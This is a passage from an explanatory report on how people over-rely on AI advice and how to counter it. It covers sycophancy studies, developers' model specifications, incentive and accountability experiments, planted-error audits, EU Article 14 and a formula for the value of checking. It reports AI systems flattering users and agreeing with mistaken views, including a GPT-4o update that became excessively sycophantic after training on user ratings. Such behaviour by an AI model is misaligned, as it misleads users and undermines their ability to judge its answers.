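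To test whether training on any new style would reduce accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', which suggests that something about warmth, not the training process itself, reduced accuracy. Instructing models to be warm, without extra training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

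Standard tests could easily miss the problem. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on well-known tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. An organisation choosing an assistant should therefore test the finished product, with its persona, on messages like those its users send, including some with emotional remarks and mistaken beliefs.

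The study tested models, not people's decisions, so it can't show whether warmth made anyone rely on them more. But the warm version was less accurate, so if people trusted it as much as the original, their trust would be less well calibrated.

### Agreement with the user

Warmth can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when those users are wrong. A study in *Science*, reported in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, found that chatbots were on average 49% more likely than humans to affirm a person's existing view. People who got advice on a personal conflict from a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less likely to apologise. They preferred the sycophantic chatbots to more candid ones, even when the advice was bad.

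An AI's agreement with a user is useful evidence only if the AI would have disagreed when it had reason to. Suppose a user is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 48 questions and both are wrong on 8, so they agree on 56 and are right on 86% of those.

Now suppose the AI sees the user's answers and switches to them on half of the 44 questions where they disagree. It changes 16 right answers to wrong ones and 6 wrong answers to right ones, so its accuracy falls to 70%. The AI and the user now agree on 78 questions, but their shared answer is right on only 54 of them, or 69%. A user who still treats agreement as a strong sign that an answer is right will be overconfident.

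This harm might not show up in RAIR and RSR because they include only cases where the user and the AI disagree. In the example, the AI was right in 32 of the original 44 disagreements and is right in 16 of the remaining 22, the same proportion, so the user's RAIR and RSR could stay the same even though the AI helps less. To detect this, testers can ask the AI the same questions with and without a user's opinion and compare its answers.

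### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training Claude, calls for answers that convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has. It rules out white lies, flattery and deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy, but it also objects to unnecessary warnings and caveats.

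Askell and Carlsmith say that a model should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This standard differs from appropriate reliance. A student could be right to expect better answers from the AI than from their own work, and still learn less by using it.

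The document also lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, but they cannot have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes the rules "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On dependence, OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims to benefit users, not to maximise revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

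The models don't always meet these aims, as Anthropic acknowledges in its document. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports compliance rates of 72% to 89%, depending on the model. Those rates cover the Model Spec as a whole, so they don't show how often a model flatters users or expresses too much confidence. They also don't measure how people use the models' output.

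Training can work against a developer's stated aim. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI said the update's changes included an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people prefer flattering answers, as the *Science* study found, training on their ratings can reward flattery.

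### The dispute over a plainer manner

In the medical experiment, first-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers, which is some evidence for a plainer, more hesitant manner. But it also made people less willing to use the AI, a serious drawback if they already use it too little or would turn to a worse source. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the wording with the intended users instead of requiring the same expressions of doubt everywhere.

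General hedging also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and adds "I'm not sure" to all of them. The phrase is then no more informative than the AI's overall error rate of 20%. If the AI instead adds the phrase to 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, 60% of the answers with the phrase are wrong, compared with 10% of those without it. The phrase then works as a real-time signal, but this requires a model that can detect many of its own errors. People may also learn to ignore constant hedging, as they do a fixed disclaimer.

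Developers can make a model's manner plainer by removing flattery, exaggeration and automatic agreement, while still having it state well-supported answers directly. This need not make the answers worse, since the cold models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues were about as accurate as the originals or better. The study did not test whether people would follow good advice from such a model as readily. Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid a plainer manner, since users who prefer flattery could move to a more agreeable competitor.

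## Pay, accountability and checks run by organisations

An organisation can change the conditions in which people use an AI without changing the AI or its interface. It can pay people for correct answers, hold them accountable for their decisions, insert known errors into the work, or give the same case to two people. These measures suit organisations that buy an AI product and can't redesign it. They also address a cause of over-reliance that better signals don't, which is that an employee paid per finished case gains little from checking the AI's output.

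### Paying for right answers

Across five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would nearly always be wrong.

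Without pay, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. In the first two experiments, which involved no pay, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in one and from 44% to 3% in the other. In the remaining three, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

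| How the AI and the pay rule appeared | Pay for accuracy | Declined: no AI / AI | Right: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rule stated once | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| AI on request, rule stated once | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| AI on request, rule repeated at every question | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| AI on request, rule repeated at every question | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
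| AI's answer always shown, rule repeated | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| AI's answer always shown, rule repeated | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Pay led people to ask the AI slightly less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 when the rule was repeated. It also made people with the AI more accurate, but they remained far less accurate than people without it. When the rule was repeated and the AI answered on request, paid participants with the AI declined only 8% of questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, that is an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without the AI lost about half a cent a question, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

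The incentive may have failed because people's beliefs were wrong. When a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If we read that as a probability, answering was the right choice given what they believed. A larger reward would not have helped them see that the AI was wrong.

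### What an adviser that is always wrong can show

Because the AI's advice in these experiments was always wrong, researchers could separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of having a correct one. People stopped saying "I don't know" even though the AI hadn't given them the facts they lacked.

Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that the result cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe. They got no feedback and had no indication that these questions were unusually hard for an AI. The researchers also tried the questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, and these were often right on all but the hardest. Someone used to such a model could reasonably have expected good answers.

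The design also can't show whether pay made people more selective about which advice they followed. Almost all the advice was wrong, so relying on it less was likely to raise accuracy. The same fall in reliance could lower accuracy when an AI is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline advice less often when it is usually correct.

### Pay in tasks where effort helps

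In a 2026 experiment by Shaw and Nave, 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot that gave some right and some wrong answers. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each puzzle they got right, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these people consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%). They had therefore become more selective, since a general fall in reliance would have made them follow fewer right answers too.

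The paid group also received feedback, so the separate effects of pay and feedback are unknown. That group also did much better on a puzzle that both groups tried without the chatbot (64.2% right, compared with 42.4%), so much of the benefit may have come from better thinking about the puzzles themselves. Even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong advice.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, a bonus without that feedback did not raise fact-checkers' overall accuracy. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI was least sure of, raters without AI assistance were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. Among raters who saw search results and quotations, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The bonus did seem to help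 raters without AI assistance on the sentences the AI had got wrong, which were also harder for people. They got 67.1% right with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that is only just statistically significant. But the bonus didn't stop people from over-relying on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The all-or-nothing target may have been part of the problem, since a rater who improved from 65% to 75% would have earned nothing extra.

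The results make more sense if pay helps mainly where extra effort can find the answer. For example, a person can solve a logic puzzle by thinking longer, but cannot recall the colour of a cartoon turtle they never noticed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on online workers that supports this view.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

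Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for working independently as well as for accuracy. Accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, so a person may accept it even when they know they would do slightly better alone. A bonus for right answers reached independently can make up for the extra effort. If avoiding that effort is worth 3 pence to someone who would be right 60% of the time, the bonus needs to be 3 / 0.6 = 5 pence.

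The 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus another 3 if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus another 6 if they had classified the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

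| Outcome | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced outright acceptance of the AI's answers, but some participants pressed the button to classify an image themselves and then copied the answer the AI had just given. Some of the matching answers must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they copied for the money. On images where the AI was usually better than people, those with a bonus on every image accepted its answer much less often than those without a bonus, yet were slightly more accurate, which would make sense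 if many of them were copying it.

The data barely support the paper's claim that the targeted bonus improved accuracy. Accuracy rose by one percentage point overall, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and by about seven points on the images where people usually beat the AI. With 60 people in each group, both gains would normally be well within what chance could produce. The paper reports both as highly significant, apparently because its method of weighting participants inflated the effective sample size. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus.

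### Holding people answerable

Accountability means people expect to have to justify their decisions to someone. It costs less than a bonus and fits salaried work better. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), which found that people accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer errors from following an aid that other evidence contradicted.

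Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already used to answering for their mistakes, so the experimenter's instructions may have added little. Unplanned analyses instead linked performance to how accountable the pilots themselves felt. That feeling is harder for an employer to create, and the link is only a correlation, so checking carefully may make pilots feel more accountable rather than the reverse.

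Accountability may matter more when an automated aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), a more recent experiment with an AI and 40 participants, concerned willingness to share resources rather than checking advice.

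What people are held accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are held accountable at all. If an employer reviews staff only on how many cases they close, they have a reason to accept whatever the AI proposes. Paperwork can have the same effect. If staff have to justify every override in writing but never an acceptance, accepting is safer for them even when they have doubts. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances would remove that imbalance.

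### Inserting known errors

Airport checkpoint staff rarely see a real weapon, and people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. The staff also seldom learn what they missed. Airports address both problems with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or another prohibited item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported its introduction at American checkpoints, but Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

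The screener examines the bag as usual and has a limited time to respond. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe three kinds of feedback:

- If the screener spots the inserted item, a message confirms that it was artificial.
- If they let the bag through, a message tells them that they missed it.
- If they raise the alarm on a bag with no inserted item, a message says so, and they know that what they saw could be real.

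The main measure is the detection rate, the share of inserted items that a screener catches. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining data before judging an individual, because a few tests can mislead. If someone's true detection rate is 80%, their score over 25 tests has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points over 400 tests. False alarms should be recorded too, since a screener who stopped every bag would have a detection rate of 100%.

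Inserted images could measure screeners' performance without improving it. Maguire and Dunn wrote a test plan for the US aviation authorities to find out whether the images improve detection and keep it high, and whether they can measure individual screeners. Many airports use the method, but that doesn't show that it improves detection or keeps it high. Airports also don't rely on it alone. European Union rules, for example, limit screeners to 20 minutes of inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

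The method could be applied to people who review AI output, such as draft letters to customers or summaries of medical notes. The organisation would put a known error into a few outputs, mix these in with the rest, and reveal each error as soon as the reviewer had decided. It would also track how often reviewers reject outputs known to be right. Researchers already measure over-reliance this way. For example, Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in an AI's plans.

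The planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes. A fluent summary that leaves out an allergy is a better test than a misspelt name, which only tests proofreading. Omissions matter particularly because people watch less closely when a machine is also monitoring. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked either with or without an automated monitor. Of the six events that the monitor failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it.

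Frequent planted errors can also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a month, of which 10 are wrong, and the organisation adds 40 with planted errors. Reviewers now see errors in nearly 5% of cases instead of 1%. They might become more alert and catch 7 of the 10 real errors instead of 5, but also reject 3% of the 990 correct outputs instead of 1%, which is about 20 more. In that case, the planted errors are worthwhile only if missing a real error does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

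A document system, unlike a baggage scanner, may pass its contents on at once, so an altered output needs a secure label that stops it from reaching a customer or a patient's record. Staff should know that the programme exists. They should also know how often the AI really makes mistakes, as with practice failures before use. The organisation has to replace its stock of deliberate errors when an update changes how the AI fails.

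### Independent second readers

A second person can catch errors that the first one misses, provided they don't both miss the same things. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If each radiologist misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers will get past both.

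That advantage shrinks if both consult the same AI first. Wrong suggestions from an AI make radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. Suppose the AI misses 20% of cancers, and each radiologist misses 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but now both miss

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13,

or 13% of all cancers, more than three times as many as before. To keep the readings independent, at least one radiologist should record a judgement before seeing the AI's or the colleague's.

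Combining separate judgements also helped in fact-checking. When Jain and colleagues showed raters search results and quotations, single ratings were right 75.1% of the time on the sentences the AI was least sure of, while a majority vote of several raters was right 84.5% of the time. The raters judged separately, without seeing the AI's verdict, but their errors were not fully independent because they saw the same evidence.

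Another arrangement is to have two people watch the same screen, but in one experiment pairs did no better than people working alone. Skitka had 48 students fly a simulated aircraft alone and another 96 fly it in pairs. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events, although the gauges were always correct and participants knew it. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the unannounced events. Only one member of each pair pressed the buttons, and the other also had arithmetic problems to solve. Each may have expected the other to keep watch.

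A full second reading roughly doubles the human work, so it suits cases where a missed error would be very serious. Elsewhere, an organisation can have a colleague reread a random sample. That won't catch most errors before they do harm, but it lets the organisation estimate how many get through.

### The European rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, in judging creditworthiness or in regulated products like medical devices. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. With some exceptions, if a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until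 at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

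Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, so the mere presence of a human overseer is not a safeguard. Skitka's flight experiment also tested whether awareness of the bias helps. Some crews learned about automation bias and the errors it causes, some were told only that they must verify every instruction, and the rest were told only that they could verify them. Crews that had learned about the bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 and 3.84 in the other two groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

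This is some support for teaching overseers about automation bias instead of just ordering them to check. But crews that had been taught about it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions minutes after the lesson, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other crews. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how much wrong output they may accept. An organisation that wants to know how much its overseers do accept has to measure it, for example by inserting errors.

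## What determines which mechanism works

The same mechanism can help in one setting and fail in another, as with paying people for accuracy or showing them exaggerated confidence scores. Much depends on how easily people can check an answer and how often checking would reveal an error.

### The same help on two kinds of task

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested similar kinds of help on two very different tasks. In the first, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer. Of those four, one also saw a language model's explanation, another a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and a third the AI's probability for each option. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right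 on six of the ten.

Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and those with AI help got 53.5% to 60.5%. None of the additions to the AI's answer did significantly better than the answer alone. Error recovery (rejecting a wrong AI answer and giving the right one) was 16.2% with explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The differences in error recovery were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), but with 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

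In the second task, another 80 students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
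| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI's 60%. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error recovery on this task, so one set is probably a copying error. The gap in accuracy is still large.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written question, whereas people have to translate it into shapes before they can use it on a visual puzzle. That is plausible, but the models and the explanations also differed between the tasks. The researchers asked the model to justify its best choice on the puzzles, but to write a sentence or two about every option on the law school questions, which makes it easier to compare them and notice a better one. The format of the explanations may therefore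 matter as much as the task. The probabilities were also less useful on the law school questions, because the model often gave a wrong answer a very high probability.

The researchers also calculated how a simple form of selective automation would have done on the puzzles. The rule takes the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. Applied to the answers of the 20 students who saw probabilities, it would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves. This is a calculated benchmark, as nobody worked under the rule. The rule scored higher because it accepted more of the AI's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%), although it recovered from slightly fewer of the wrong ones (31.2% instead of 37.5%).

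### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice. People weigh the time and effort of solving the problem or checking the AI's answer against what they gain by being right, and accept the answer if the effort isn't worth it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking it is much easier than doing the task.

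Five studies tested the idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was the path it had taken, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, with no explanation | More often |
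| A highlighted path added to the answer | About as often on small and medium mazes, less often on large ones |
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted path | More often, and about as often as with no explanation |
| A path that turned blue after crossing a wall | Never, among 15 people |
| A bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Less often |

The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations by offering a smaller bonus for mazes that came with one. People gave up about 17 percentage points more of the bonus for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 points more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They would pay most for the explanations that reduced over-reliance most.

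Following the path was a complete check in these mazes, but explanations from a language model rarely allow one. The account still helps explain some earlier results. In the jar task of Bo and colleagues, for example, people apparently found the unfinished calculations too much work to complete.

The idea that people check more when more is at stake has less support. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but were no better at resisting wrong advice. They accepted more of it, though the difference was not statistically significant. The extra time may not have helped them check the advice. Someone who badly wants to be right, but can't tell whether they or the AI is wrong, may see following the AI as the safer choice.

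Making errors quicker to find doesn't always help people find more of them, and a quick check is useful only if it tests for the mistake the AI has made. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that lists a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent whose code sometimes had defects that caused no visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these defects, partly because they ran general checks that could not expose them.

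The effort needed to check an AI's output also determines which work is worth giving to an AI that needs full review. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting data from documents with work that requires judgement. A clerk can compare an invoice number with the original page in seconds, so the AI saves time even if the clerk checks every number. Checking a recommendation to refuse a loan may take nearly as long as making the decision without the AI.

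### When the person and the AI share evidence

An AI's answer is also less useful if it rests on evidence the person already has. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect cancer because of the same shadow, their agreement adds little. Someone who treats it as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake for yes-or-no decisions. It treats the person's evidence and the AI's as two collections of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has, and trust β is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. *H* and *A* measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is. The person's accuracy alone is Φ(√(*H*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal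 distribution, and the AI's is Φ(√(*A*/2)). If the person ignores the overlap completely, their accuracy with the AI is

Φ( (*H* + β*A*) / √(2(*H* + β²*A* + 2βλ*A*)) ).

The term 2βλ*A* is the penalty for double counting. With *H* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, the person alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 69.1%. At full trust, the two together are right 80.7% of the time if they share no clues, but only 75.3% if the person already has 90% of the AI's clues, which is slightly worse than the person alone. With the same overlap, someone who allowed for it correctly would reach 76.1%. Double counting therefore does little harm in this example, and more accuracy is lost because the AI adds so little new evidence.

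The model divides possible pairings into three regions. In the region of complementarity, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. In the region of impairment, the person would do better alone, and in the region of automation, the AI would. The table gives the boundaries for someone who ignores overlap, with *A* as a multiple of *H*.

| Overlap λ | Trust β | Impairment if *A* is below | Automation if *A* is above |
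|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no impairment | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no impairment | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.07 |

Impairment is possible only when λ is above 1 − β/2. Trusting the AI less therefore protects people from a weak AI that repeats what they know, but it also reduces what they gain from a strong one. Full trust isn't always best in this model.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Across 2,199 answers from 315 people, AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone (88.4%) did better than people using it (85.1%), so GPT-4o falls in the automation region. People using Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, so Llama is on the boundary between complementarity and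 automation.

The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The model's most surprising prediction is that a weak AI makes people perform worse, but that would require much more overlap, so these data can't test it.

The estimate of β was 0.285, meaning that people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. Distrust may not be the only reason. The AI's evidence was measured by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts, but participants saw only its response and couldn't know that figure. A simulated rule that used this figure and people's own confidence followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for participants, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, who could read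 Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. Encouraging people to follow the AI more, which reduces reliance loss, therefore suits an AI that is much better than its users. With a weaker AI, people need enough detail to judge each answer.

### When the mistakes lean one way

Two AIs with the same error rate can also affect people differently if one of them keeps making the same mistake. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people in the UK decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of symptoms. Each participant worked with two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. This class imbalance made the second AI diagnose dengue too often. The researchers chose 60 cases for each AI so that both were right exactly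 half the time.

With the unbalanced AI, participants accepted good advice far less often (RAIR of 12%, compared with 55% for the balanced AI) but also gave in to bad advice less often (RSR of 75%, compared with 58%). The researchers think people noticed that the advice was unbalanced and stopped relying on the AI, even when it was right. But the researchers had also told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, which gave them a reason to doubt that diagnosis whatever they thought of the AI.

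The unbalanced AI still influenced participants, who chose dengue more often as the session went on, even in their first answers, before they saw the advice for that case. Answering first may therefore not keep people's judgement independent of an AI they have used for a long time. It may work better to tell people which answer an unbalanced AI gives too often, so that they can doubt that answer and keep using the rest.

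### What a check is worth

The study of class imbalance kept the error rate constant, but in practice that rate largely determines whether checking is worthwhile. The average value of checking one answer is

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* − *c*,

where

- *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong;
- *d* is the chance that the check catches and corrects a wrong answer;
- *L* is the loss that each correction avoids;
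- *f* is the chance that the check makes someone drop a right answer;
- *G* is the loss from dropping a right answer;
- *c* is the cost of the check.

A difference of one percentage point in how often people reject right answers can decide whether a check on an AI helps or hurts. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 40% of its errors. Each mistake, whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, counts as a loss of 1,000, and each check counts as a loss of 5. If people reject 2% of the right answers, the check's average net value per answer is 20 − 19 − 5 = −4. If they reject only 1%, it is 20 − 9.5 − 5 = +5.5.

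When *L* and *G* are equal, the formula agrees with a rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). That rule recommends human review if the chance that an answer is right is below

1 − *r* − *c*/*L*,

where *r* is the chance of an error remaining after review. In the example, *r* is 4.9% if people drop 2% of the right answers and 3.95% if they drop 1%, so the limit is 94.6% in the first case and 95.55% in the second. The AI is right 95% of the time, so review is worthwhile only in the second.

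Real reviewers can reject far more than 2% of right answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials. People overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and right advice in 20.8%, so they rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (*d*) and about 28% of the right advice (*f*). Accepting all the advice would have raised their share of appropriate decisions by 11 points.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and objected to 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection had changed the outcome, with *L* equal to *G* and ignoring the time and effort of checking, reviewing would have improved results only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. But the experts rarely changed their own ratings after objecting, so *d* and *f* would both be lower if measured by final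 decisions. The experts also caught larger errors more often, with 55% of planted four-point errors caught compared with 29% of two-point errors.

### Why rarer errors make checking harder to justify

A stronger model has a lower *p*, so a check helps less and there are slightly more right answers for people to wrongly drop. In the table, *G* stays at 1,000 and *c* at 5.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *f* | *L* | Value of a check |
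|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI in the example | 5% | 40% | 1% | 1,000 | +5.5 |
| A stronger AI | 1% | 40% | 1% | 1,000 | −10.9 |
| The same AI, with less suspicious users | 1% | 25% | 0.5% | 1,000 | −7.5 |
| The same AI, with costlier errors | 1% | 40% | 1% | 10,000 | +25.1 |
| The same AI, checking only a risky group of answers | 8% | 40% | 1% | 1,000 | +17.8 |

With the stronger AI, a check would lose money even if people never dropped a right answer, because it would cost 5 and avoid a loss of only 4. When accepting a wrong answer and dropping a right one cause equal losses, lowering *f* by one percentage point helps as much as raising *d* by (1 − *p*)/*p* points. That is 19 points when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 99 points when it is wrong 1% of the time. So as the AI becomes more accurate, evidence that helps people recognise a right answer becomes much more valuable than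 a general reminder to be suspicious.

People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare, as airport screeners are with weapons. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports it in a visual search experiment. People who expect to find nothing should also raise fewer false alarms, so *f* may fall along with *d*, as in the third row. Adding reviewers may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who all see few positive cases can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same cases.

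Checking can still be worthwhile as models get stronger, because organisations may give them work in which each mistake does more damage. It can also be worthwhile if it covers only the answers most likely to be wrong, as in the last row, but this requires a signal or a known error region to identify those answers.

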